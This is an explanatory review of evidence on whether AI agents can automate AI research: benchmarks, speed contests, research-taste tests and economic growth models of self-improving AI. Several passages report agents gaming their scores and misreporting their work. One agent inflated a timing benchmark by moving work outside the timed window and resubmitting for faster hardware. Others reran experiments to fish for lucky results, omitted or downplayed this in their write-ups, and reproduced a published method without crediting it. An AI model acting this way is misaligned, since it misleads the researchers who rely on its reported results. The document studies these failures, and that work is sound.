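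Meng and colleagues also report that 78% of the searches that continued past their best score (18 of 23) ended on a lower one, while the rest equalled it. Nearly every agent had reached its best score before its last attempt. In the weaker runs, agents misdiagnosed what the model lacked or wrote examples that didn't match the behaviour it needed.

All the agents also used worked reasoning and sample tool use that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote, so the base model was learning largely from a much stronger model.

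### Repeated rounds across several subjects

A commercial model has to be good at many things at once, and data that improves one skill can damage another. In *ParetoRSI-Gym*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could improve a model in mathematics, science, medicine, finance and code together over repeated rounds. The name refers to Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one thing better and nothing worse.

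In each of five rounds, the agent followed principles it had written as it searched Hugging Face, a public library of datasets and models, and decided which data to add to a growing pool. It then chose a model from any earlier round to train further, saw the new model's scores and answers in all five subjects, and revised its principles before the next round. The researchers kept a second set of test questions hidden throughout and used it for the final results, which makes this test harder to game than Curation-Bench.

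Three agents each worked on three base models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. For each run, the researchers took the model from the round with the best visible scores and tested it on the hidden questions. Claude Code with Opus 5 gained 2.3 points on average, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol gained 0.6, and an open agent called CheetahClaw lost 0.3. Most of Claude Code's gain came from one model, Ministral-3-3B, which improved by about 5 points. Olmo 3 hardly changed. The largest single gain was in medicine, from 23.7% to 38.5%, and came partly from teaching Ministral to finish its answers with an option letter.

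Later rounds did not reliably improve on earlier ones. The last of the five rounds was the best in two of the nine combinations of agent and model, close to the one in five expected by chance if all rounds were equally good. With Claude Code, the model from the final round scored only about 1 point higher than the starting model, less than half the gain of the best round.

Mathematics scores fell the most. In all nine combinations, the final model scored lower in mathematics than the model the agent had started with, by between 0.2 and more than 16 points. The largest loss was CheetahClaw's with Olmo 3. The agents also failed to find a good compromise between subjects. In 43 of 45 cases, some other round had done better in a given subject than the round that ranked best on the agent's visible scores, by 2 points on average.

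The agents' choice of data suggests that progress stopped because they reused their favourite datasets more than they worked out what each model needed. Two runs by the same agent shared about 24% of their combined datasets, compared with 7% for runs by different agents, and the overlap was no higher when both runs trained the same model. Agents also added fewer new sources as the rounds went on.

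Wang and colleagues also ran a single model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, in three harnesses. A harness is the software that supplies a model's tools and manages its memory. The model gained 4.3 points in Codex, 2.6 in Claude Code and 0.2 in CheetahClaw. Each figure comes from one run, but Rank and colleagues saw a similar effect on PostTrainBench, where GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% in OpenAI's harness and 7.7% in an open-source one. An agent's score can therefore rise because its harness improved, even if the model is no better at research.

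### Training a model to do post-training

The agents in the tests described so far used whatever post-training skill they already had. Gao and colleagues tried to teach agents this skill, and first needed practice tasks. Agents did most of the work of converting tests written by people into these tasks. They screened recent conference papers and a library of evaluations for usable tests, located the data and got the scoring code to run. This turned 547 candidates into 281 working environments, each with a measurable goal for training a model.

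Stronger models then attempted post-training in these environments. Gao and colleagues kept 324 sessions in which the trained model improved and the agent avoided common mistakes, such as cheating or leaving the model unable to end its replies. Fine-tuning Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on records of these sessions raised its PostTrainBench score from 13.1% to 30.0%, above the 27.8% that GPT-5.5 scored in the same set-up.

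Much of the gain was in reliability. The original model completed at least one training run on only 15 of the 28 tasks, and the fine-tuned one did so on all 28. Filtering the sessions also appears to have mattered. On the twelve-task version of the benchmark, where 100 means matching the developers' models, training on fully filtered sessions gave a score of 53. Filtering only for good conduct gave 31, and filtering only for results gave 26. The teachers were weaker than GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that scored 29.5% on the full benchmark, so the student may have overtaken them by learning only from their better sessions.

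Filtering could only keep sessions in which the stronger teacher models succeeded. Those models rarely improved a small model at hard mathematics, so few of those sessions passed the filter. The fine-tuned agent scored zero on competition mathematics in the twelve-task version.

### Improving a weaker model and improving oneself

In all of these experiments, the agent is far more capable than the model it trains, which makes the task easier. A strong agent can already recognise good answers, spot the small model's mistakes and write or find examples that correct them, so it is passing on existing knowledge. This advantage could not continue through a loop, because an agent training its own successor would have to get the successor to do things that the agent can't do.

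PostTrainBench provides evidence for one part of the loop, that general progress makes models better trainers. Newer models are better at post-training than older ones, although their developers mostly did not train them specifically for it. No one has yet tested whether a better trainer produces a better frontier model, or how much better. Gao and colleagues' fine-tuned agent would suit a direct test because it is small enough to retrain with little compute. It could post-train a new copy of its own base model, and the researchers could compare that copy with the original agent on PostTrainBench. They plan to explore this kind of self-improvement but have not yet done so.

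The closest example from a company also involves training a weaker model. The Decoder reports that an OpenAI researcher used a rather vague prompt to ask GPT-5.6 Sol to post-train Luna, a smaller model in the same family. Sol had to find the right training configurations, choose the chips, start the training script and check that it was running properly. Kathy Shi, a researcher at the company, said a team of senior researchers might previously have worked on this. The job is more realistic than any of the benchmarks, but the instructions suggest Sol was using an existing training recipe and software.

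The small scale of these tests is another reason for caution. Most of the models have 7 billion parameters or fewer, and an agent can run several complete experiments in a day. For a frontier model, a single full-scale attempt may be too expensive to repeat, and small experiments can mislead, as Microsoft AI's did with its two data mixtures. An agent that finds good data by trying ten versions and keeping the best would need another way to choose if it could afford to try only one.

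The benchmarks also test skills, such as school mathematics and writing short Python functions, for which people have spent years publishing datasets and recipes. An agent can do well by finding these datasets and recipes. In one of Gao and colleagues' examples, an agent that succeeded on GSM8K began by choosing two public datasets of mathematics problems. A frontier developer trying to teach a model something new has no such collection to search, so its agents would have to create both the training data and the test.

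## Tests of agents that change training code and devise methods

Post-training is only one part of the research loop, which also includes improving training code, choosing experiments and inventing methods. Agents are now very good at speeding up a small training program when they can measure whether each change helped. On short, well-defined problems, the best model also chooses experiments more efficiently than expert researchers. But in 2026 tests, agents failed to match a recent human invention or to write a publishable paper on an open question.

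### Making training code faster

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes a test that the company runs on every model it releases. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. It rewrites the code, times it and tries again. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

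The human figure doesn't show how far a person could get with a week or a month. Also, a 52-fold speed-up is possible only if the starting code is very inefficient. Engineers have already spent years tuning the code that trains frontier models, so an agent would probably find much less to improve there.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study by a group that evaluates AI models, tested people working with a model on a similar job. It randomly assigned participants to Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast. Nobody worked without AI, so the pilot measures what the newer model adds, not the full uplift from using AI.

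Public speed contests are a harder test because people have already optimised the code. In the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants train a language model with 124 million parameters on eight H100 chips until its prediction error on unseen web text falls to a fixed level. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes.

AI agents share credit with human contributors for four of those records, or about 5%. All four agents were specialised research systems, not general coding assistants. One of them, Station, found that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting for months.

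All four records applied or adapted known techniques, whereas about a third of all records since January 2025 contained an idea that was new to the field. But four records are too few to show that agents are less inventive than people, because four chosen at random from all the records would include no new ideas about 20% of the time.

Unoriginal changes can also be very useful. Simple or moderately difficult ones account for 21-fold of the total 31-fold speed-up. For example, one contestant made training 30% faster mainly by switching to a newly released software library. The original ideas may matter more outside the contest. The contest's third record introduced Muon, a new optimiser (the rule for adjusting a model's parameters during training), which Chinese developers later used to train Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

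Another version of the contest counts training steps instead of minutes. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports 153 unassisted runs of this version by 18 models. Each run had eight H200 chips and no internet access. The starting script needed 3,290 steps, and the best human entry needed a claimed 2,600. Fable 5 reached 2,726 in just under nine days, closing 82% of the gap. Opus 5 closed 54%, GPT-5.6 Sol 36% and GPT-5.5 8%.

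These are each model's best results. For most models, Prime Intellect started at least three runs and continued the best one beyond the first day if it looked promising. No run beat the human entry or produced a fundamentally new method. Most of the models found similar ideas and differed mainly in how they handled noise. Two runs of the same training script give slightly different results, so a small gain may be luck. Weaker models often rejected an idea after one bad run or after a bug in their own code. The strongest models repeated borderline experiments and retested old ideas whenever the recipe changed. Fable 5 also tried pairs of changes that helped together, although each change made results worse alone.

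### How much improvement an agent can buy

An agent may make progress at first and then stop finding improvements. METR measures this with the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and people would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value than people only below that budget. The measure assumes that an agent's returns diminish faster than a person's, which has been true in most tests so far.

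METR's researchers estimated that human contestants need about 16 hours, or $2,500 of labour, for each 1% cut in NanoGPT's training time. They based this on interviews with two prolific contestants and a language model's estimates of the effort behind each record. They then had six models try to improve on a March 2026 record, with up to $10,000 each for model fees and computing. Opus 4.8 cut the training time by about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 by about 1%. The apparent gains from the two older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, disappeared when the researchers repeated the measurements.

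The resulting horizons depend heavily on the estimated cost of human work, which is very uncertain.

| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Even $14,400 is far less than the roughly $250,000 of human labour that METR's researchers estimate had gone into the contest. Most of the agents' costs came from experiments, so a more efficient set-up would save money. It would probably not increase the largest speed-up much, because the agents' progress had already slowed.

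The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 70% of the agents' changes but described them as "mostly fiddling with knobs". The rejected ones included a change that stopped training as soon as the measured error reached the target. The maintainer was more impressed by a faster way of loading data, which GPT-5.5 found by examining how long each training step took.

One contest is to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, as quickly as possible on a single A100 chip. Hiverge, a company that builds research agents, held the record at 1.98 seconds. In the best of five runs, the agent Fable 5 cut this to 1.83 seconds, an improvement of 7.6%. Its main idea was to start with shrunken images, which take less computation, and move to full-sized ones later. People had long used this technique on larger images, but it had not appeared in the public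 CIFAR-10 entries.

Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 failed to beat the record. Both had considered the same idea but did not try it. In one run, Opus 4.8 wrongly assumed that an existing solution already included it.

Roughly two-thirds of the 22% improvement that the timing software recorded for Fable 5 was not real. The agent had moved some of the work outside the timed period and paused for 60 seconds before timing began so the chip could cool. It also resubmitted its code to try to get a faster machine. People had to audit the code and run it 200 times to measure how much faster the training really was.

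### Choosing experiments

Good research also depends on deciding which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, a skill that researchers call taste. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures this skill separately from coding by dividing the work between two agents. The model being tested proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a second agent, always Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code. The eight tasks cover subjects such as selecting pretraining data, fine-tuning and modelling human preferences, and each attempt can use up to 40 hours of computing on one H100.

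For comparison, 24 experts attempted the same tasks with the same coding agent but no AI help in designing experiments or interpreting results. Jaffe and Sherburn used the best human attempt on each task as the baseline and compared how much computing the model and the expert needed to reach the same score. If the expert needs 20 hours and the model needs 10, the model has a compute multiplier of 2. Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost $282 on average, including the computing, compared with about $9,100 for the experts' attempts.

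The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then. But the quality of their final results relative to the experts' has doubled about every 15 months, with no sign of acceleration.

The two trends are compatible because progress usually slows late in an attempt. Suppose an expert reaches a score of 0.9 after 20 hours and takes another 20 to reach 1.0. A model that finishes its 40 hours at 0.9 has used twice as much computing as the expert needed for that score, so its multiplier is 0.5. A later model that finishes at 1.0 has a multiplier of 1, which is double the earlier model's, though its final score is only 11% higher. A company short of chips would benefit from the higher multiplier even if final scores barely improved. A loop that depends on getting better results than earlier models would need final scores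 to rise too.

Models also depend on a clear score. On four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and the validation data, so the model had to build its own measure of progress. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The fall is not statistically significant with so few tasks, and the comparison is somewhat unfair because the experts could see their scores. The direction is still plausible, because researchers at the frontier often have to work out how to measure an improvement before they can make one.

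The best experts also handled noise better. They first measured how much results varied between repeated runs, then ignored any gain smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training.

To assess originality, Jaffe and Sherburn had Fable 5.0 search the literature and classify 540 of the models' chosen solutions. None contained a component new to the field. The experts' solutions didn't either, and most combined published techniques. Each attempt was limited to 40 hours on one chip, which may be too little to show whether models can invent something.

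Anthropic tested its models' research judgement using real sessions from early 2026 in which one of its researchers and Claude were investigating an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing. Staff found 129 moments at which the researcher had taken an unproductive detour, showed various models only the work up to that point, and asked what to do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It rated the suggestion from Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, as better 51% of the time. For Mythos Preview, in April 2026, it did so 64% of the time.

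The test includes only moments when the person made a poor choice, so even a weaker researcher could win most of the comparisons. These figures therefore don't mean that Claude now has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative because every model faced the same 129 moments, though the judge was also a Claude model and may have favoured suggestions that resembled its own.

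Models do less well when choosing between whole research projects. Anthropic built a benchmark called TASTE from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, which experienced researchers had compared. Fable 5 picked the same proposal as the researchers 60% of the time at its highest reasoning effort and 48% at its lowest. Guessing would give 50%. Other researchers would agree with the benchmark's answers an estimated 77% of the time.

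Human agreement was even lower at first, when the researchers' preferences matched those of outside colleagues only 53% of the time. It improved after they discussed their scores and discarded the ones they were unsure about. Reliable labels are scarce even among experts, which is a problem for training a model to have better taste.

### Open problems

In April 2026 Anthropic reported on a project in which agents chose the methods and designed all the experiments, but people supplied the problem and the scoring. The problem was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, which matters when each model in a data loop labels data for a more capable successor.

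The score runs from a floor, the weak supervisor's own performance, to a ceiling, the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. The share of the gap recovered is

(score reached − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

Two researchers recovered about 23% in roughly a week. Several Claude agents, working in parallel and sharing their findings, recovered 97% in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of computing. If the two researchers worked ordinary 40-hour weeks, the agents had about ten times as many hours.

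The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The agents had found a way to score very well in the small test setting, and supervising a frontier model is harder. Someone who saw only the 97% figure might reasonably have concluded that the problem was almost solved.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether agents could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published. Their evaluation, InnovationEval, compared the agents' methods with SDPO, the method described earlier that lets a model learn from feedback such as error messages. The agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, had not seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours, no internet access and a strong existing method to improve on.

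Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but its method slowed training. The figure fell to 15% when Owen and Bye compared results after similar training times and excluded gains from outside the task's scope. Sol also appears to have copied techniques it already knew. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

Both agents inflated their results by repeating almost identical training runs and benefiting from random variation. In its transcript, Fable 5 described some of these reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". In its write-up, it mentioned them only in passing and for only some of the measurements, while Sol did not mention its reruns at all. Both agents' write-ups described in detail supposedly new mechanisms that contributed little, and hardly acknowledged earlier work.

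Newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper also fell short of its result. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding SDPO, without naming it in the write-up. Fable 5.1 started to implement the method but gave up after several failed experiments. Fable 5 also fell short when the researchers gave it the text of the paper. The agents therefore had trouble both with thinking of a new idea and with making a known one work.

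InnovationEval compares agents against a human method that succeeded well enough to publish, and many human projects with the same budget would also have failed to match it. No people attempted the task under the agents' conditions, so the 15% is a share of one successful project's gain, not a comparison with a typical researcher.

Models fell similarly short on FrontierML, a benchmark from Synthetic Sciences that covers a broader set of problems, according to the news site Radar Digital. In November 2026, five models attempted 25 machine-learning challenges with 12 hours and access to H100 chips. They had to devise their own experiments and measures of success, and all five fell below the target.

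Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used no score in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* In their "shadow evaluation", an agent works on the question behind an unpublished paper, and the researchers who wrote that paper review the result. The agent cannot look up the answer, and the reviewers know the subject extremely well. Two agents running Opus 4.8 each received one such question, $3,000 for model fees, separate credit for chips, and six days to write a paper for a leading conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model that works on tables of data is facing an unfamiliar kind of data.

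The authors gave the papers 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections. They praised the literature reviews and recognised several hypotheses from their own early work. The agents had also handled the engineering, including hundreds of GPU-hours of experiments and repeated failures of rented machines. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed collaborators beforehand, and most expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors.

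The agents failed mainly because they gave up on good ideas too soon. Each began with its most ambitious hypothesis, tested it on a small or artificial dataset, and dropped it within ten hours. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a direction after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When one experiment was repeated with GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent instead spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days and left about 100 hours unused, according to R&D World.

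The agents could also ask other AI systems to review their drafts. Their AI reviewer rejected every version across fifteen rounds and identified many of the problems that the human experts later raised. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims in response, but did not redesign the experiments. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI may be better at verifying research than at generating it, and that reinforcement learning could exploit this gap. But a useful verifier has to pass good work more often than bad, and this one never reviewed a good paper, so it may simply reject everything.

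Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Opus 4.8 is also older than the models that did best in the *TasteVal* and Prime Intellect tests. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the evaluation with newer models and more papers.

### Cheap trials, noise and new ideas

An agent that makes training code 52 times faster can still fail to write a good paper because bad ideas can take much longer to rule out in research than in code optimization. Suppose one idea in 50 works. If a trial takes two minutes and gives a clear score, an agent will find a successful idea in under two hours on average. If each trial takes a week, it will need almost a year. When trials are that slow, choosing the right experiment matters much more than running many of them quickly.

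Testing many ideas is less useful when the results are noisy. Suppose an agent tests 1,000 ideas, of which 20 really work. All 20 pass its test, but so do 5% of the useless ones, by chance. That adds 49 false successes, so about 71% of the apparent improvements are worthless. Retesting all 69 and keeping only those that pass again would leave the 20 real improvements and two or three false ones. The stronger agents in Prime Intellect's experiment used repeated trials in roughly this way.

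Keeping the best of several runs has the opposite effect. With the same test, a useless change has a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. The agents in InnovationEval inflated their results this way. A successor trained with Fable 5's supposedly improved method would have gained nothing from it, and one trained with Sol's would have gained less than reported. Checking such results also takes people's time, which reduces the benefit of having agents run the experiments.

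Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking in the shadow evaluations. The agents dropped appealing claims when the evidence went against them and supplied code to reproduce their results. They may have reported their work accurately because they had no score to raise. If so, the clear scores that help agents make progress also make them more likely to exaggerate it.

Researchers disagree about how much the lack of new ideas would slow the research loop. Anthropic argues that major breakthroughs arrive years apart and that most progress comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it. The NanoGPT records partly support this, since simple and moderate changes produced most of the speed-up. But the easy gains came mainly from catching up with published research. Later records relied more on original ideas, and each 1% improvement from those took roughly eight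 times as much effort as one from ideas copied from elsewhere.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a post about the shadow evaluations, argues from Amdahl's law that the loop would be slower because the work agents do badly would limit the overall pace. The amount of such work is uncertain because Kirgis and colleagues do not know how much of frontier AI development requires open-ended research and how much consists of improving a well-defined score.

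## Growth models of AI research that feeds on itself

By Amdahl's law, a project that spends a tenth of its time on labelling goes only 1.11 times faster when labelling becomes instant. In general, if AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster and leaves the rest alone, the whole goes

1 / (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*)

times faster, which approaches 1/(1 − *p*) as *s* grows.

The law assumes that a project needs every task in fixed amounts. A team with nearly free labels might instead use ten times as many, and the better data might make up for some missing experiments. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, therefore adds a third factor to the share of tasks that AI performs and its productivity at them, namely the strength of the bottlenecks. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives a formula for this. If AI can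 do unlimited amounts of a share *p* of the tasks, research speeds up by at most

(1 − *p*)^(−1/(1 − σ)).

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. At σ = 0, no input can make up for another, and the formula reduces to Amdahl's law. At σ = 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses, the limit on the speedup is 1.31 instead of 1.11 when a tenth of the tasks are automated, and about 62 instead of 5 when 80% are. People who agree on which tasks AI can do may therefore still disagree by a factor of ten about how much faster research could go.

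### A condition for acceleration

A speed-up in research, however large, is a one-time gain unless the faster research makes the next round faster still. Economists can use a standard model of research to work out when this happens.

Let *A* be software efficiency, the amount of AI work that a fixed set of chips can do. When *A* doubles, the same chips can run twice as many equally good AI researchers. Leaving out a constant that only sets the units, the model is

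growth rate of *A* = *A*^(−β) × *R*^λ,

where *R* is research input. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.4, each doubling of *A* cuts the growth rate by about 24% unless research input rises. The exponent λ measures how much extra research helps at any one time. If λ is 1, doubling the input doubles the pace. It is lower if researchers duplicate one another's work.

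Research input combines labour *L* with computing power for experiments, *C*:

*R* = *L*^α × *C*^(1 − α).

The exponent α, between 0 and 1, is the weight of labour. If α is 0.5, doubling labour alone raises research input by 41%, while doubling both labour and compute doubles it.

Now suppose that AI does all the research labour and the number of chips stays fixed. Labour then rises in proportion to *A*, and *C* doesn't change. Research input grows as *A*^α, so *R*^λ grows as *A*^(αλ). Multiplying by *A*^(−β) gives

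growth rate of *A* ∝ *A*^(αλ − β).

Progress speeds up only if αλ is greater than β, meaning the extra AI labour more than makes up for the growing difficulty of finding ideas. The table shows this for λ = 1 and α = 0.5, assuming the first doubling of *A* takes six months.

| β | Change in growth rate with each doubling of *A* | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Up 7% | 45 months |
| 0.5 | None | 60 months |
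| 0.6 | Down 7% | 84 months |

In the first row, the growth rate would double only after ten doublings of efficiency, which is about a thousandfold gain, so a loop can cross the threshold without any sudden leap. If that row's pattern continued forever, *A* would become infinite after about seven and a half years, so the equation must fail at some point. The loop in the last row is dying out, but it still delivers a thousandfold improvement in seven years.

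### Estimates of the returns to research

Eth and Davidson illustrate the threshold with an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month. Two papers are enough to double its efficiency, after which the same chips can run two copies. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, then 3, then 4.5, and progress keeps slowing. If each takes 50% more papers than the last, the doublings take 2 months, then 1.5, then about 1.1, and infinitely many of them would finish in eight months. The threshold is where each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last.

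The returns to research, *r*, express this as the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. In the notation above, *r* equals λ/β. If labour were the only input, progress would accelerate whenever *r* exceeded 1.

Researchers usually estimate *r* by dividing the growth of efficiency by the growth of research input, both on a logarithmic scale. Tadepalli, for example, estimates that the efficiency of running models at a fixed standard has grown about 2.5-fold a year, while staff at leading companies has grown about 2.4-fold. The logarithms are 0.92 and 0.86, so *r* is 1.07. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, counted published papers as the research input, and Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimated *r* from computer vision.

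| Source | Field | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, cited by Eth and Davidson | Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.3 | 0.7–2.1 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.9 | 1.1–3.2 |
| Tadepalli | Running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.5 |
| Eth and Davidson | AI software as a whole | None | 1–4 |

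Epoch AI's central estimates of *r* for other kinds of software run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Eth and Davidson's range is higher than most because they adjust for gains that the other estimates miss, though they base these adjustments on judgement rather than measurement. Better fine-tuning and faster ways of running a model multiply the gains from better pretraining, which might double *r*. Counting new abilities, and not only old ones achieved with less compute, might double it again.

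Most of the central estimates are above 1, but the evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. Counting only papers on language misses ideas from other fields. For example, the Transformer, the design behind current language models, uses a type of shortcut between layers that owes a lot to work on computer vision. Counting only company staff leaves out academic research. Ho and Whitfill suspect that academic inputs have grown more slowly, and if so, the true returns would be higher. For software progress, the other side of the ratio, they had only an average rate and had to assume that it was constant.

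A deeper problem is that economists built the model for whole economies, in which the number of researchers grows by a few percent a year, while automation might multiply that number a thousandfold. The model also treats progress as adding more copies of the same researcher, but no number of copies of GPT-2 would do useful research. Smarter AI might therefore raise the returns well above these estimates, or lower them if intelligence has grown more slowly than efficiency.

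Even if returns (*r*) are below 1, progress could be fast for a while. Eth and Davidson give an example in which *r* is 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation takes a month. Each doubling then takes 35% longer than the last, but software still improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year.

### The dispute over computing power

Copying an AI supplies more labour but not more chips. If experiments need a lot of computing power, α is small and the threshold is much harder to reach, because αλ > β means that *r* must exceed 1/α. Ho and Whitfill guess that about two-thirds of a leading company's research spending goes on compute. In a competitive market, spending shares reflect how much each input matters, so α would be about one-third and *r* would have to exceed 3. No central estimate in the table is that high, though some of the ranges extend past 3.

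That calculation assumes that α stays the same however abundant labour becomes. Whether it would depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out the condition for each case:

| Elasticity σ | Labour and compute | Condition for acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | Can replace each other | λ > β |
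| Exactly 1 | The equation above | αλ > β |
| Below 1 | Need each other | β < 0 |

In the last case, extra researchers eventually add nothing because they don't have enough chips to work with. Research input stops rising, and progress can speed up only if ideas get easier to find as the field advances. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible, because human researchers alone could then have started an explosion.

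They estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their resources between computation and staff from 2014 to 2024. Computation became much cheaper relative to wages over that period. For each 1% rise in wages relative to the price of computation, the companies used about 2.6% more research compute per employee, which gives a σ of 2.58. A shift this large suggests that computation can replace staff in research.

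The second calculation assumes that testing a method for a frontier model takes an experiment of nearly frontier size. Whitfill and Wu therefore replaced raw compute with the number of such experiments a company could afford. Frontier training runs had grown so fast that each experiment became more expensive relative to wages. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, as they would if researchers couldn't do without the experiments. This time the estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

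Neither result is convincing. Allowing for the size of frontier models reversed the answer, but it shouldn't have changed it at all if raw compute were the right measure. The second calculation has a worse flaw, because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute and assumed that it was always one-third of training compute. This in effect held the number of frontier experiments constant, although that number is one of the two inputs they were studying. The whole dataset has 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

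Eth and Davidson think research could find ways around a shortage of chips. More efficient software reduces the compute each experiment needs. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute, which suggests that small experiments can sometimes replace large ones. Abundant AI labour could also check every experiment for mistakes and stop it as soon as the result was clear. Some improvements, such as better prompts and tools, hardly need large experiments.

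The first of these replies is weaker if experiments must be nearly as large as frontier models. A method that makes training twice as efficient reduces the compute each test run needs, but the company can use the same method to train a frontier model that is effectively twice as large. As Whitfill and Wu point out, the number of near-frontier experiments it can run then stays the same. Eth and Davidson themselves lower their range for *r* to about 0.5–2 if hardware is fixed.

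People who run these experiments also expect compute to be the main constraint. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies to imagine each employee replaced by 30 AI copies that thought 30 times as fast. Labour would rise 900-fold while compute grew at its usual rate. The researchers estimated that progress would be between 2 and 20 times faster. In the model above, those answers imply a value of αλ between about 0.10 and 0.44. If λ is 1, the estimate of 1.9 for language models implies a β of about 0.53, so even the most optimistic answer falls short of the threshold. A lower λ would also lower β and could reverse that conclusion. The interviews date from March 2024, before anyone had much experience of AI agents doing research.

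The researchers disagreed most about how much better experiments could get. One thought that people already choose them well and that noisy results limit any further gain. Another suspected that a few experiments produce most of the value, in which case better selection could help enormously. Cunningham (2025), in the draft *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds*, traces this kind of disagreement to how good ideas are distributed. If they are scattered at random, researchers can find them only by testing one after another, but if they follow a pattern, a clever researcher can work out where to look. The NanoGPT contest and the two data mixtures at Microsoft AI suggest that AI research has some of both.

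Fixed compute could also limit the loop if better algorithms need more chips to be useful. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) discusses evidence that many past improvements in algorithms helped large training runs much more than small ones. In an extreme case, a better algorithm would bring no benefit until the developer had enough chips to use it. AI researchers could then invent one algorithm after another without producing a better model. But the pattern may partly reflect what developers chose to look for, since those who expected more chips every year had little reason to search for methods that worked best without more chips.

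### The time needed to train a new model

In the growth equation, every improvement immediately increases the supply of AI labour. This is roughly true of a faster way to run an existing model, but a better pretraining recipe helps only after someone has trained a new model with it. If training takes two months, there can be at most six generations of models a year, however quickly the research goes.

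Eth and Davidson answer that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs. If training became 30 times more efficient, a developer could cut the length of a run to a third and still use ten times as much effective compute. If the first run took two months and each later run took two-thirds as long as the one before, an endless series of runs would take six months in total. Long training runs would therefore delay a runaway loop but not necessarily prevent it.

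This works only if each generation improves efficiency enough to allow both a shorter run and a better model. Developers could also rely more on fine-tuning, which is quicker than pretraining. Some delays would remain either way, because one experiment often has to finish before researchers know which to run next. Ho and Whitfill note that the standard model has no such limit, so given enough AI researchers, it predicts almost infinite progress in almost no time.

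### Running out of easy improvements

The exponent β represents ideas getting harder to find at a steady rate, but agents seem to run out of useful ideas more abruptly. In March 2026 the researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent tune a small training program for about two days. It tried around 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, which together cut training time by 11%. Karpathy described the improvements as real but not groundbreaking. If the same agent had run for another month, it would probably not have kept cutting training time by 11% every two days.

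Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI research agent to a robot that helps people pick apples but can only reach up to a certain height. The robot quickly clears the lower branches, and people have to pick the rest. Adding a person would then increase the harvest, but adding another robot of the same height would not. In this model, a company should therefore use agents first, then return to human work until a more capable agent is available.

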